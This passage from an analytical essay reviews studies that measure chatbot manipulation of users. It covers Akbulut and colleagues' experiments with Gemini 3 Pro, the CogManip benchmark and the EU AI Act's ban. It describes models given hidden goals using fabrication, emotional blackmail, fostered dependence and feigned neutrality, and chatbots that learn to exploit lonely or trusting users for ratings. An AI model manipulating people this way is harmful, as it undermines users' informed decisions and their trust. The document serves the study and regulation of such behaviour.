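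Meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, can also conflict with first-order ones. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. If someone vaguely wishes he liked opera, for example, a recommender shouldn't necessarily fill his feed with it. They also warn against replacing what people want with what they would want after calm, informed reflection. Some people think their truest preferences appear when they are emotional, so using calm reflection as the standard favors some people's meta-preferences over others'.

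Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rational they are, unless the observer makes assumptions about values. Ruth's record of 200 days in a row would fit a girl who loves mathematics or one who hates it but can't bear to lose her streak, so someone has to ask her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, but they note that a platform may lose money by respecting the answer.

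The third test seems the best of the three for adults who have been asked. For a child, a parent or teacher has to judge the method, which means asking again, for example, whether the program gives her reasons or bypasses her judgement.

### Efficacy and propensity

Researchers who test chatbots for manipulation mostly measure two simpler things: efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. The largest study to measure both is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), in which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro.

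The study included nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, separate groups considered a public policy (3,603 people across the three countries), an investment (3,309) or a health supplement (3,189). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. One version of the model was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

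The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and ended up on the side that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the study's counts:

| Topic | Information cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, talking to the model changed many more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant further difference. In health, however, only the model told to manipulate beat the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it duller on health topics, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

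Some people acted on their new views. In the finance experiments, about 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version put part of a real bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy experiments, 40% agreed to sign a petition in line with the model's goal, compared with 34%. Neither version significantly affected what people did about the supplements. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, so nobody suffered any real loss.

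Another language model measured propensity by checking every reply in the policy experiments for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the share of people who changed sides was only slightly higher with the model told to manipulate, at 49% compared with 46%.

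The links between single techniques and changes of mind were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed another group or cast doubt on the participant's sources of information. These correlations don't establish causation, since the model may, for example, have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure efficacy and propensity separately, and their results support this.

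Neither number measures manipulation by itself. Good arguments change minds too, which is why the study uses the name "persuasive efficacy". Manipulation is also hard to count when people can't agree on whether it is present. The judge that counted techniques was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Experts' labels for a small sample of the difficult replies agreed only slightly with the judge's, and not at all with those of ordinary raters.

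The survey afterwards provides some evidence about covertness, although the study doesn't use it for that purpose. In the policy experiments, participants rated the model's helpfulness at about 4.2 out of 5 whether or not it had instructions to manipulate them. For giving a balanced and objective perspective, they rated it 3.5 with those instructions and 3.7 without them. These ratings suggest that many participants didn't notice that both versions argued for one side throughout.

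A result from one country or topic may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for instance, they were more likely to commit to some action even though their beliefs strengthened less.

### A benchmark with simulated users

Experiments on thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people with GPT-4o. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between emotional support, rules with unclear limits, civic questions, shopping and life plans. Each of 13 models had a four-turn conversation in every scenario. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and making the user dependent.

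Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. These four are also among the five most capable models in the comparison. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

The scores don't measure how often these models would manipulate people unprompted. Even in the standard test, the model is told that it is a "dialogue-guiding AI", given a hidden target and a list of the user's vulnerabilities, and asked to plan how to reach the target. The judge is told not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model planned it. This probably inflates every score. Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model got the same instructions.

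Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 and collected another 4,000 conversations. One set of instructions told the model to steer the user towards a particular option, keep the conversation going or increase the user's dependence. The other told it to give full, objective information and respect the user's autonomy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores changed as follows:

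| Strategy | Told to steer | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Making the user dependent | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Conceding a small point to win a larger one | −0.23 | −0.39 |

When told to steer, DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on emotional pressure and less on invented facts, and the simulated users' resistance fell. When told to respect autonomy, it used less of both, and the users' resistance rose. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions had much effect on resistance. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment training but didn't test that explanation.

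DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated less under both sets of instructions, which the paper presents as a sign that the model manipulates without being told to. This doesn't follow, because the standard test already gave the model a hidden target. A more modest reading is that a company's instructions can change which techniques a model uses as well as how many.

Instructions to respect autonomy also raised the scores for some subtler strategies, including "strategic sandbagging" (hiding a preferred answer by pretending to be neutral). Across the benchmark, simulated users resisted more in conversations with higher sandbagging scores. The judge may therefore be marking some honestly neutral advice as manipulation.

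Akbulut and colleagues measured real people's beliefs directly, so they have better evidence than *CogManip* on whether a model's propensity to manipulate predicts its efficacy. *CogManip* reports a correlation of −0.89 between a model's total manipulation score and users' resistance, which appears to conflict with the finding that propensity is a poor predictor of efficacy. But the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversations. The users were also built to respond to manipulation, because GPT-4o played them with instructions that gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model touched on a weakness. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated users, and found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, roughly double the rate with real participants.

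Both studies give the model a written goal, so they could easily miss influence that a model has learned from users' ratings, such as the therapy chatbot's targeting of trusting users.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has a legal definition of prohibited manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the conditions are cumulative, so a case has to meet all of them:

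- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

An early draft of the EU AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

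The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, and penalties were due to follow that August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (2025). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act more broadly on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the ban among the rules covered. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it has not postponed the ban on manipulation.

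#### A learned incentive without a human intention

Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for good ratings, and the chatbot learns to exploit lonely users although nobody at the company wanted this. The word "purposefully" in the ban seems to exclude this case, but the words "or the effect" suggest that it is covered, since an effect needs no plan. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets the ban as applying even when there is no intention to manipulate.

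*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* support that reading. Under the guidelines, providers must not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way. For example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques has to take proportionate precautions, such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls. The prohibition therefore depends on how the system is likely to behave, including behaviour it learned by itself. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, so a court could still give "purposefully" more weight.

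Even on the broad reading, the law prohibits certain results but not the incentive that leads to them. A company may reward a chatbot for approval as long as the chatbot isn't likely to impair people's decisions and cause significant harm. A therapy chatbot that talks a recovering addict into taking heroin could well fall under the ban. The booking chatbot deceives people, but a lost dinner reservation is hardly significant harm. Ruth's streaks would almost certainly be legal. The ban would be hard to apply to a feed that makes millions of people very slightly more partisan, because each person changes so little.

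Since 2 December 2026, the same article has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The text of this ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), does not require proof of a distorted decision or significant harm. An authority can establish a breach from the image and the lack of consent, but to establish manipulation, it also has to show what the person would otherwise have decided.

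That is natural drift again, and the baseline is just as hard to choose. *Beyond possessive agency*, a critique of EU and UK law, objects that such rules treat agency as something an individual possesses, while recommenders on TikTok and YouTube blur the boundary between the user's agency and the platform's influence. It is hard to say what someone who has used a feed daily since childhood would have decided without it.

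Evidence will be scarce too. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, cited by Carroll and colleagues, warns that companies that personalise everything may be unable to reconstruct what a given customer saw. The Commission's guidelines exempt scientific research on how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, so laboratories can study the techniques. But Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low because causing participants real harm would be unethical. Such experiments can show that a system impairs people's decisions, but the law also requires significant harm. To prove that harm, an authority will probably need records of what happened to real users.
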